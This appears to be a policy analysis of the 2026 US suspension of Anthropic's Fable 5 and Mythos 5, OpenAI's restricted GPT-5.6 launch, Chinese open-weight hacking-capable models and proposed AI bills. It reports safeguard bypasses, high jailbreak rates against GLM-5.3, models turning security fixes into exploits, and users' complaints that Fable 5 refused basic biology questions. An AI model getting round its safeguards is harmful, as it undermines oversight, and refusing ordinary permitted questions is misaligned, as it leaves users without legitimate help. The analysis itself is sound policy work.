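The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this but gave no rate, which matters because nearly all requests are harmless. In a hypothetical case, if one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99 percent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, then out of a million requests it would stop 99 of the 100 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. With real figures, most flagged requests would probably still be harmless.

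*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. Anthropic also let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 and planned to charge credits for using it after July 7, a date it later moved to July 12. The charges had more to do with the model's price than with the government, but customers faced all these changes at once.

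Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It will give officials early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, so they can test both before a broad release. It will quickly tell officials about serious safeguard bypasses and misuse, and share its reports on attackers with them before publication. It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing. Finally, it will work with other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

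The early access could be useful, particularly the access to safeguards, since the June bypass involved them. But Anthropic did not say how many days the tests would be given or what result would hold a model back. The computing power it offered would help a poorly funded testing office, but would also make that office dependent on a company it tests.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced similar conditions when he lifted the controls. No statute lists these conditions, and another developer in the same position couldn't know whether it would get the same terms.

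### OpenAI's thirteen days

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to start with a small group that the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came three weeks after Trump's June 2 order set up a voluntary review, and before officials had finished designing it.

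Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". About 20 companies received access, and OpenAI did not publish their names. The Information reported that Altman told staff the limited preview was the best route to a wide release as soon as possible. In public, he called it bad news and objected to the government picking winners and losers.

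The administration cleared the launch after more testing, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. In an interview that day, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026), and said that OpenAI had made many changes. Outsiders can't tell whether those changes made the model safer, because neither side published a list of them.

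The government's request to delay GPT-5.6 did less damage than its order to withdraw Fable 5 after launch. No customer had yet built anything on GPT-5.6, and the approved companies could use it while the government kept testing. The withdrawal order caused hundreds of millions of people to lose access to Fable 5. Security teams that relied on Mythos 5 to find flaws also lost it for two weeks, even though the order was meant to protect networks.

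OpenAI described its limited launch as voluntary, and no legal order required it. But the government had just shut down the best product of OpenAI's main rival, so OpenAI's consent is weak evidence that developers will accept such requests when they don't fear the consequences of refusing.

### What the delays cost the companies

There is no public figure for the revenue Anthropic lost to the suspension. Its sales were growing too fast for the effect of a 19-day suspension to stand out. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sales in the first half of 2026 were 14 times those of a year earlier. Growth then slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter, but nearly all of the suspension fell in the second quarter.

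Spending data allow a rough estimate of the sales Anthropic lost during the suspension. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, which uses data from businesses that pay through Ramp, found that Fable 5 accounted for 11.4 percent of their spending on Anthropic's models in the month after its return. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If Fable 5 would have earned the same share of revenue in June, its 19-day absence reduced sales by about $275 million, or 2.4 percent of the quarter's revenue. If customers instead ran all the same work on Opus 4.8, at half the price, the loss was about $140 million.

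Both figures are far below the nearly $2 billion that a one-month delay to Anthropic's entire growth curve might cost. The suspension covered two models. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale, and its popular programming tool, Claude Code, ran on them. The estimate could be too low if the new refusals and usage limits reduced demand in July.

OpenAI's loss is also uncertain. Willison quotes the *Financial Times* as reporting that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35 percent during the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, with GPT-5.6 boosting sales. That is an increase of about $10.4 billion a year. If the new models caused all of it, and the limited launch delayed it by 13 days, OpenAI lost about $370 million. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the growth would have happened without the new models.

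Some of Anthropic's customers may have left for rivals. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had lost 3.1 percentage points of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers can send requests to models from many companies. Most of that share went to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai launched on June 16, according to the paper. The weekly data are less clear.

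| Developer | Share, June 9–15 | Share, June 23–29 | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −15% |
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −10% |
| Google | 8.7% | 7.3% | −16% |
| Tencent | 13.2% | 10.6% | −20% |
| MiniMax | 15.6% | 11.3% | −28% |
| Xiaomi | 14.3% | 15.1% | +6% |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% | +55% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 6.7% | New |

Google, Tencent and MiniMax all lost a larger fraction of their share than Anthropic did, although nobody had suspended their models. The timing also suggests that GLM-5.2's launch was the main cause. Use of the older GLM-5.1 stayed below its usual level for the first three days after the order and rose only when Z.ai announced the new version. The suspension may have made developers more willing to try GLM-5.2, but a good, cheap model would have gained users anyway.

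The change in Anthropic's traffic also depends on the starting week. Traffic fell by 5 percent from the week of Fable's release to the end of June, but was still more than a fifth above its level in the week before the release. OpenRouter's customers can change models more easily than most, so their behaviour probably overstates how many Anthropic customers switched.

Ramp's figures for July show no exodus of businesses from Anthropic. The share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5 percent, while OpenAI's share rose by 0.2 points to 39.7 percent. Fable 5 brought in about three-quarters as much money as Sol, the best version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Ramp attributes the gap to Fable 5's price, which was double Sol's. That is a likely explanation, but Fable 5's refusals and interrupted launch may also have contributed, and the data can't separate these effects.

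Anthropic may have lost more goodwill than customers. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* also tracked discussions on Hacker News and Reddit, where developers were at first angry with the government. By July 2, the day after Fable came back with new limits, they were angrier with Anthropic. Developers can evidently blame a company for a restriction that officials imposed.

### The share offering

The order came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had confidentially filed to go public earlier in June. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared its predictions from before and after the suspension.

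| Forecast | Before the order | During the suspension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annualised revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Most likely time of the offering | December 20, 2026 | December 15, 2026 |
| Late end of the likely range | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Chance of an offering by May 21, 2027 | 88% | 78% |
| Low estimate of value after 90 days | $750 billion | $627 billion |

The order hardly changed FutureSearch's central forecast, but it made a bad outcome more likely. FutureSearch's low estimate recovered to about $720 billion after Commerce lifted the controls. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks before the forecast December date, so any lasting damage did not stop it from going public. These forecasts come from one company, and rising valuations of comparable firms helped hide the order's effect.

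Anthropic's prospectus still warned investors that similar restrictions could return and do "significant reputational harm" whatever their final outcome, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported. Investors can price a known review period fairly easily, but an order that could come at any time is much harder to plan for.

Nobody has published figures for the user projects that stopped, the harmless requests that the new classifier refused, or the flaws that went unrepaired while defenders lacked Mythos 5. Nobody has measured the suspension's benefit either, and if it prevented an attack, the government hasn't disclosed it. The harms and benefits therefore can't be fully compared.

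### Licensing without a law

The June 12 order was literally a licence requirement. According to FutureSearch, Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials can send such a letter without first writing a general rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from most of the procedures and court review that apply to other federal agencies. A developer can still bring a constitutional claim, but a court is unlikely to settle it before the model is out of date.

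Two think tanks that rarely agree reached nearly the same conclusion. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the president now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it. Conner argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that together the steps amount to one. OpenAI's wait for a "green light" supports his argument, since a company free to release its model would not have needed one.

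The libertarian Cato Institute opposes approval regimes of every kind, but its paper *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the improvised one may be worse than an FDA for AI. A regulator set up by Congress has to base its decisions on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals. Anthropic instead had to negotiate privately with the officials who had shut its product down. It had worked with the government on pre-release testing, and nothing had suggested that export controls might follow.

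Londoño's comparison is convincing about procedure but less so about speed. Fable 5 was back within three weeks, whereas a drug company that receives a clinical hold or a refusal often waits for months. Officials using informal power can both suspend and reinstate a model quickly. A large part of the danger is that a developer on good terms with the White House might even prefer informal power to a statute.

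Conner gives two examples of how a president could abuse such power. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee, giving one party better AI for its campaign. Or the president could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which his family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that either has happened. But the names of GPT-5.6's first customers were secret, so the public couldn't have checked.

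Pressure over content would be even harder to detect. Unlike drugs, chatbots answer questions about elections, wars and the president. Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI", and Conner fears that officials could privately demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. A developer losing millions of dollars a day would have a strong reason to agree and keep quiet. The published test under China's filing rule covers political content, whereas an American developer might face unwritten demands.

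Anthropic's history with the administration makes the suspicion of favouritism reasonable. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reports that a federal district court found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. But in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. Both rulings concern the Pentagon dispute, not the export order.

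The evidence on whether the export order was retaliation is mixed. Commerce didn't restrict GPT-5.5 even though, by Anthropic's account, it could find the same flaws without any bypass. That fits retaliation, but it also fits a fear of the stronger model beneath Fable's safeguards. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and still had to limit its launch. Amazon, whose researchers wrote the report, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and had little reason to want it shut down. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the policy analyst Dean Ball couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. If officials had to publish their reasons, people could compare how they treated similar companies.

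### The case for an emergency power

Suppose somebody did find a bypass that turned Fable 5 into Mythos 5 for anyone who used it. Attackers could do a lot of harm in the days it would take a court to schedule a hearing, and Congress would need months to pass a law. The developer could switch the model off itself, but it would lose sales and might disagree about the danger. Somebody outside the company therefore needs the power to act within hours. Conner accepts this and grants that the action in June may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

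A suspension can be worthwhile even when the evidence of danger is weak. If it costs $275 million, it is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of a $1 billion disaster by more than 28 percentage points, or that of a $100 billion disaster by more than about 1 in 360. Counting users' losses would raise both thresholds. More importantly, the calculation should count only the harm that the suspension prevents. If a criminal can get the same help from Haiku, suspending Fable prevents almost no harm, however severe the attack.

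This calculation changes as officials learn more. On the first night, they might reasonably have put the chance of a serious bypass at a few percent. After the comparison with weaker models, their estimate should have fallen sharply unless they had other evidence. If emergency suspensions lapsed after a few days unless officials could justify them to a judge, officials could still have acted on the first night, but they would have had to defend continuing the suspension through the other 18 days.

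Some critics thought Anthropic had invited the order. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a weapon, a government will eventually believe it. This helps explain the politics of the decision but is a weak justification for it, because a developer that warns about its own model shouldn't be worse off than one that says nothing. If candour leads to a shutdown, other developers will be less candid with the officials who test their models.

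On the night Claude Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, it called for strong regulation that applied equally to every frontier developer. This position serves its interests, since a delay that its rivals share hurts it far less than one it bears alone. OpenAI, which waited 13 days that summer, had the same reason to want a rule that both companies could read in advance.

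## Open-weight models from China and the search for an international rule

A rule that treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike would still not bind Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that gives away some of the strongest models in the world. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026 and began selling access to it. It published the weights on November 4. Anyone can now download them from Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), and no regulator can recall those copies.

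### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot wrote on its Kimi website that K3.1 Pro is its July model, Kimi K3, with much more training. The extra training also made the model better at breaking into software. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot left out both when it trained the version it meant to publish, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

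Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test. A model receives the code of a program such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
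| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the security material had a real but small effect. The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points with the material included, and leaving it out reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This is probably because finding flaws to exploit takes much the same skill as finding flaws to fix, so a developer can't remove one ability and still offer a first-rate programming assistant. People who have the weights can also retrain the model on security material, which may restore the 9.5 points.

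Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. Like American developers' promises, this standard depends on what rivals do. Moonshot defended K3.1 Pro by comparing it with closed models that had been public for at least three months. If a law delayed closed models, the standard would delay Moonshot's models too, but only for as long as Moonshot chose to follow it.

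Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the published model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach that level on the institute's simulated corporate networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi took over a small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few attempts. Kimi never refused a task, and each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

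Mythos 5 is one of the two models that the US government suspended in June. Just 148 days after Anthropic released it to selected partners, anyone in the world could download a model that did as well on these tests.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

How much a national rule can achieve depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag for each major open model by counting the days between the first time a public closed model scored at least as well and the release of the open model's weights. He used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights.

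By December 3 the same comparison gave 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The 64-day figure is more useful for judging a release rule because it measures how long people had to wait to download a model as good as Fable 5.1.

Other researchers get longer lags with other methods. Epoch AI averages the gap on its own index over many months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* look only at hacking.

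| Source | What it measures | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General ability, K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of software tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
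| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Hacking, K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

The split between public and private benchmarks is the biggest concern for anyone relying on the low figures. Developers can train a model on questions that resemble a public test, so open models may look closer to the frontier than they are. The gap also depends on the skill. Kimi was two months behind in general but five months behind on AISI's networks. Moonshot removed security material, which may explain some of that difference, though Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trails by even more on Epoch AI's hacking index.

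AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its July estimate of their lag behind closed models may be slightly too long. The estimate combined two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks.

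It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, then four to seven in July 2026, and thinks it has stayed about the same since. Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, which would mean open models are catching up. But METR's newer figure of 3.6 months, for all frontier models, would remove that advantage. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will pull ahead where they can train directly on feedback from their users. For hacking, four to seven months seems the best working range.

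### How long a national gate protects

If a country requires a review before its developers can release a model, the review can keep a new capability from the public only until someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. The delay therefore can't last much longer than the lag between frontier and open-weight models, even if the law allows a longer review.

If open models lag closed ones by four months, a ten-month review would protect people for the first four. During the other six, criminals could download an equally capable open model while law-abiding customers waited for the closed one. The best model on the market would then be an open one that nobody can monitor. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, but failed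 against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of open models. A review longer than the lag would push customers towards these models.

The time before *L* runs out is valuable if defenders use it. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders who got early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Anthropic published that figure at the end of September, so the defenders found an average of at least about 57 flaws a day.

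A flaw stays dangerous until someone has written a repair and users have installed it. If that takes *R* days, defenders must find the flaw at least *R* days before the open model arrives, so they can close about 57 × (*L* − *R*) flaws in time, where *L* is in days. The repair times in this table are invented.

| Time to repair and install | Flaws closed if *L* is 4 months | Flaws closed if *L* is 7 months |
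| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 1,700 | 6,800 |
| 30 days | 5,100 | 10,300 |

When repairs are slow, the longer lag lets defenders close four times as many flaws. Speeding up repairs by 60 days helps exactly as much as adding 60 days to the lag, and a government can do more to speed up repairs than to delay Moonshot's releases. If defenders had only 64 days, which is the lag by Raschka's general measure, repairs that take 90 days would come too late for every flaw.

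The defenders' position is worse than the formula implies, because publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 in computing, the model built an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who merely loaded a web page. The method worked on six recent versions of Firefox.

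Defenders can also run out of time to fix flaws. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recounts that so many critical flaws were disclosed in October 2026 that some called it "Black October", and that emergency responders were strained. Lambert thinks the strain may mean that the system is working, since more people are now patching. A longer review would not help defenders who already know of more flaws than they can fix.

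A delay of a few months helps much less against biological weapons. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached ordinary patients about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. That was exceptionally fast, yet it is longer than any lag in the table. A gate would have to keep the biological capability from spreading at all, and a national gate can't do that once a foreign developer is able to publish it.

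The protected period could be longer than *L*. Researchers measure *L* from when a closed model becomes public, but its developer has usually had the model for weeks by then (42 days for Mythos Preview). Giving trusted defenders access at the start of those weeks would lengthen their head start by the same amount without making customers wait longer.

The other is imitation through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Forkast reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable model. If much of Kimi's capability came from Fable, delaying Fable's release would also have delayed Kimi, and the full lag would start only when the review ended. If none of it did, the limit of *L* stands. The truth is probably in between, but nobody has published a measurement.

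### Would strict rules hand the lead to China?

American opponents of approval regimes often say that China would overtake the United States while American developers waited for approval. How worrying that is depends on the size of the American lead, which some commentators overestimate and others underestimate. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Axios declared that China had "just erased" America's AI lead. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, objected that the claim rested on one benchmark and that this kind of argument had convinced Washington many times before.

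British and American government testers soon found evidence that supported his view, at least for hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent on their test, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Yet K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 only a few months later, so a model can score far below its rivals and still be only months behind them.

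The gap in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The difference between the two sites may not reflect the gap between the countries, since China could spread its work across many smaller centres. American developers do not have a lead of years, despite a roughly fourteenfold advantage at the largest site.

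The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the resulting shortage has affected Chinese developers. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it launched K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Some banned chips probably still reach China, though. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

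Chip controls that slow Chinese developers down may also encourage them to publish their models' weights, the one kind of release that no foreign regulator can reverse. A developer with too few chips to serve its own customers has a good reason to publish the weights and let companies with more chips run the model.

People who favour strict rules reply that a country with a comfortable lead can delay releases and stay ahead. This is a good argument if the delay is short. A 30-day review would still leave three months of a four-month lead in products, and the lead inside the laboratories need not shrink. If the worry is military power, the models a country possesses matter more than the ones it sells, and the government could use a model for defence during its review.

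The commercial margin is thinner. A 30-day delay would use up nearly half of the 64 days between Fable 5.1 and Kimi. If Trump had signed the order he declined to sign in May, and officials had used its full 90-day period, Fable 5.1 would have reached the market 26 days after people could download Kimi, its equal. Mozilla found in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader at 60 percent of the price, so customers who didn't want to wait would have a cheaper alternative. *My bets on open models* argues that the long-run contest is mainly about economics, because developers need revenue to pay for the next round of investment. If that is right, developers that lose sales this year could fall behind technically later.

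If Chinese developers are close behind, a review therefore has greater drawbacks and protects people only briefly, while a larger lead reduces the drawbacks and gives defenders more time. Anyone who expects China to catch up soon has a second reason to doubt a strict American pre-release review, but anyone who thinks the lead is large should find a one-month review easy to accept. Neither view supports a review that lasts most of a year.

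The lag also limits what the United States could achieve by regulating its own open-weight developers. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure when it came out on December 1. A law that stopped Amazon from publishing it would not have denied any capability to criminals who already had Kimi.

### What each state gains by cheating

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the foreign rivals that a national law doesn't reach. The two governments would face the same temptation as the two developers in the race to release, but no court could fine them for breaking the agreement. Only the other government could penalize a violation, by no longer complying itself or by cutting off something the violator needs, such as chips.

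By breaking the agreement, the American government would give its companies extra months of sales and a longer lead. The Chinese government would get a chance to catch up, and businesses around the world would adopt its companies' open-weight models. But both countries run power stations and banks on software that the same models can be used to attack.

China's own draft rules suggest that it takes this danger seriously. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. AsiaOne reports that the draft cites threats to critical infrastructure and core government systems. If officials treat publishing weights as an export, China could end up with a stricter limit on dangerous open-weight models than the United States has.

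A country that breaks an agreement to pause development gains more the longer its rival takes to notice. At the rate of progress METR estimates, a country that advanced for six months while its rival stood still would have models that could complete tasks about 3.2 times as long as the rival's models could. If the rival noticed within a week and resumed development, the advantage would be about 5 percent. An agreement can therefore survive strong temptations to cheat if breaches are obvious, but may collapse even when the temptation is weak if they are hidden.

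Releases are easy to see, and foreign governments can test a model as soon as its developer sells access to it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot launched on July 16, with plans to publish the weights by July 27. The UK and US governments tested it during the brief period when Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights.

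Moonshot left a similar gap of 12 days between launching K3.1 Pro as a hosted service and publishing its weights. An agreement could make this practice a rule, for example by requiring a gap of 60 days. Checking compliance would not require inspectors, and defenders would get about seven more weeks. Moonshot could sell access in the meantime, though its shortage of chips would make the wait costly. But detecting a breach would not undo it, because copies of the weights would remain in circulation, so the threatened penalty would have to be enough to prevent the first violation.

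Outsiders can measure a model's abilities more easily than they can verify what its developer did to make it safe. They can test how well K3.1 Pro hacks, but without the unreleased version, they can't confirm that Moonshot's data removal lowered its score by 9.5 points. An agreement should therefore set limits on measured abilities and let developers choose their methods.

Secret training and internal use are the hardest to check. Belfield's proposal relies on tracking chips, since many steps in their supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while goods on the nuclear export-control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Under his plan, every advanced chip would have an identity number and be listed in a registry, and auditors would carry out random chip counts. Auditors could also send coded challenges to chips in a data centre. A late answer may mean that the chip is busy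 with an undeclared training run, though the auditor would learn nothing about the work itself.

Belfield proposes that an international agency certify each country's rules, and that only certified countries be allowed to import advanced chips. He modelled this on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers access to civilian technology in return for inspections. Access to imported chips becomes a weaker incentive as Huawei's chips improve, and it was never likely to sway the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips.

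Kimi is also an example of the problem with inspecting only the largest training runs. Moonshot more than doubled its model's score on the hacking test, from 33.3 to 81 percent, by adding post-training to its existing base model instead of training a new one. Inspectors would have to count the computing used for post-training too, and distinguish it from serving customers, which can use the same chips.

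### What governments have agreed so far

In November 2026, there were three attempts at an international agreement within about three weeks. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, contains the most detailed promises. According to The Next Web, the signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. A developer could therefore keep these promises and still release any model it chose.

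The United States and China, the two governments that would have to restrain each other, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. The shared alerts could still be useful, since a developer that learns how a rival's model escaped from a test can check its own.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His proposal would include every country, but a Secretary-General cannot bind member states, who have not yet said what the overseers could inspect.

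A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact". According to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain will promote it during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The G20 is a good place to try because its members include the United States, China and the European Union, but it normally works by consensus and its declarations aren't law. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law, so Britain, like Anthropic, would prefer not to move first.

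The United States and China have talked directly about AI before. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That pledge was easy to make because neither government wanted to hand those decisions to a machine, whereas a rule on releases would require each to give up something it wants.

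Experts from the two sides already agree on a good deal. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report, whose co-leaders came from Beijing and Cambridge, recommends that countries coordinate their safety tests so that the results are comparable, and that they verify whether developers keep their commitments. But the report examined 24 countries and found most of them better at setting up institutions than at testing models or checking compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Many governments couldn't yet carry out their part of an agreement they signed.

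Open-weight models may gain the next dangerous capability before Guterres's deadline of November 2027. K3.1 Pro failed on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, has beaten it. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of them could beat it between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027, Martin reports.

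## The bills before the US Congress

An international agreement probably won't arrive before the next dangerous model does, so any binding check on American developers would have to come from Congress. By early December 2026, its members had put forward three serious proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block a dangerous one. None of the bills would override stronger state laws. They differ most in how they treat a model that nobody has shown to be either safe or dangerous.

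### Approval, inspection or verification

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Under the bill, private testers known as independent verification organisations would examine advanced models, and a developer couldn't release one until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the White House's current practice into law. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had already argued that AI companies should have to accept independent monitors inside the company to evaluate and report risks.

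Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and later a discussion draft. Their bill would station government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also promised civil penalties, due process and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

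According to Targeted News Service, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on the same day as the SAFE outline. She had introduced the first version in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who hasn't formally joined the new one. The act would set no binding federal safety standards. Private verifiers would assess the models, and the government would step in only when it found a serious danger.

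| | MONITOR | SAFE AI | FRONTIER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status on December 4 | Introduced in the Senate | House discussion draft | Revision of a July House bill |
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company | Private verifiers |
| Condition for release | Government approval | Federal safety standards | No federal standard to meet |
| How the government blocks a model | By withholding approval | By the Commerce Secretary's decision | By an order against a dangerous model |

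Congress has quickly become more ambitious. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, was mainly meant to gather test data that would help Congress decide what to do later. When FRONTIER first appeared in July 2026, the legal scholar Charlie Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. By December, Hashim and colleagues rated its successor the least prescriptive of the three bills.

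### Who is covered, and how an emergency order works

*The FRONTIER Act*, the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, details how a law without an approval requirement could still stop a model. It sorts developers into three tiers.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish transparency reports; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
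| Large | Also has $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also publish a safety framework, register, and hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | The same two measures at $5 billion and $10 billion | Also keep a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

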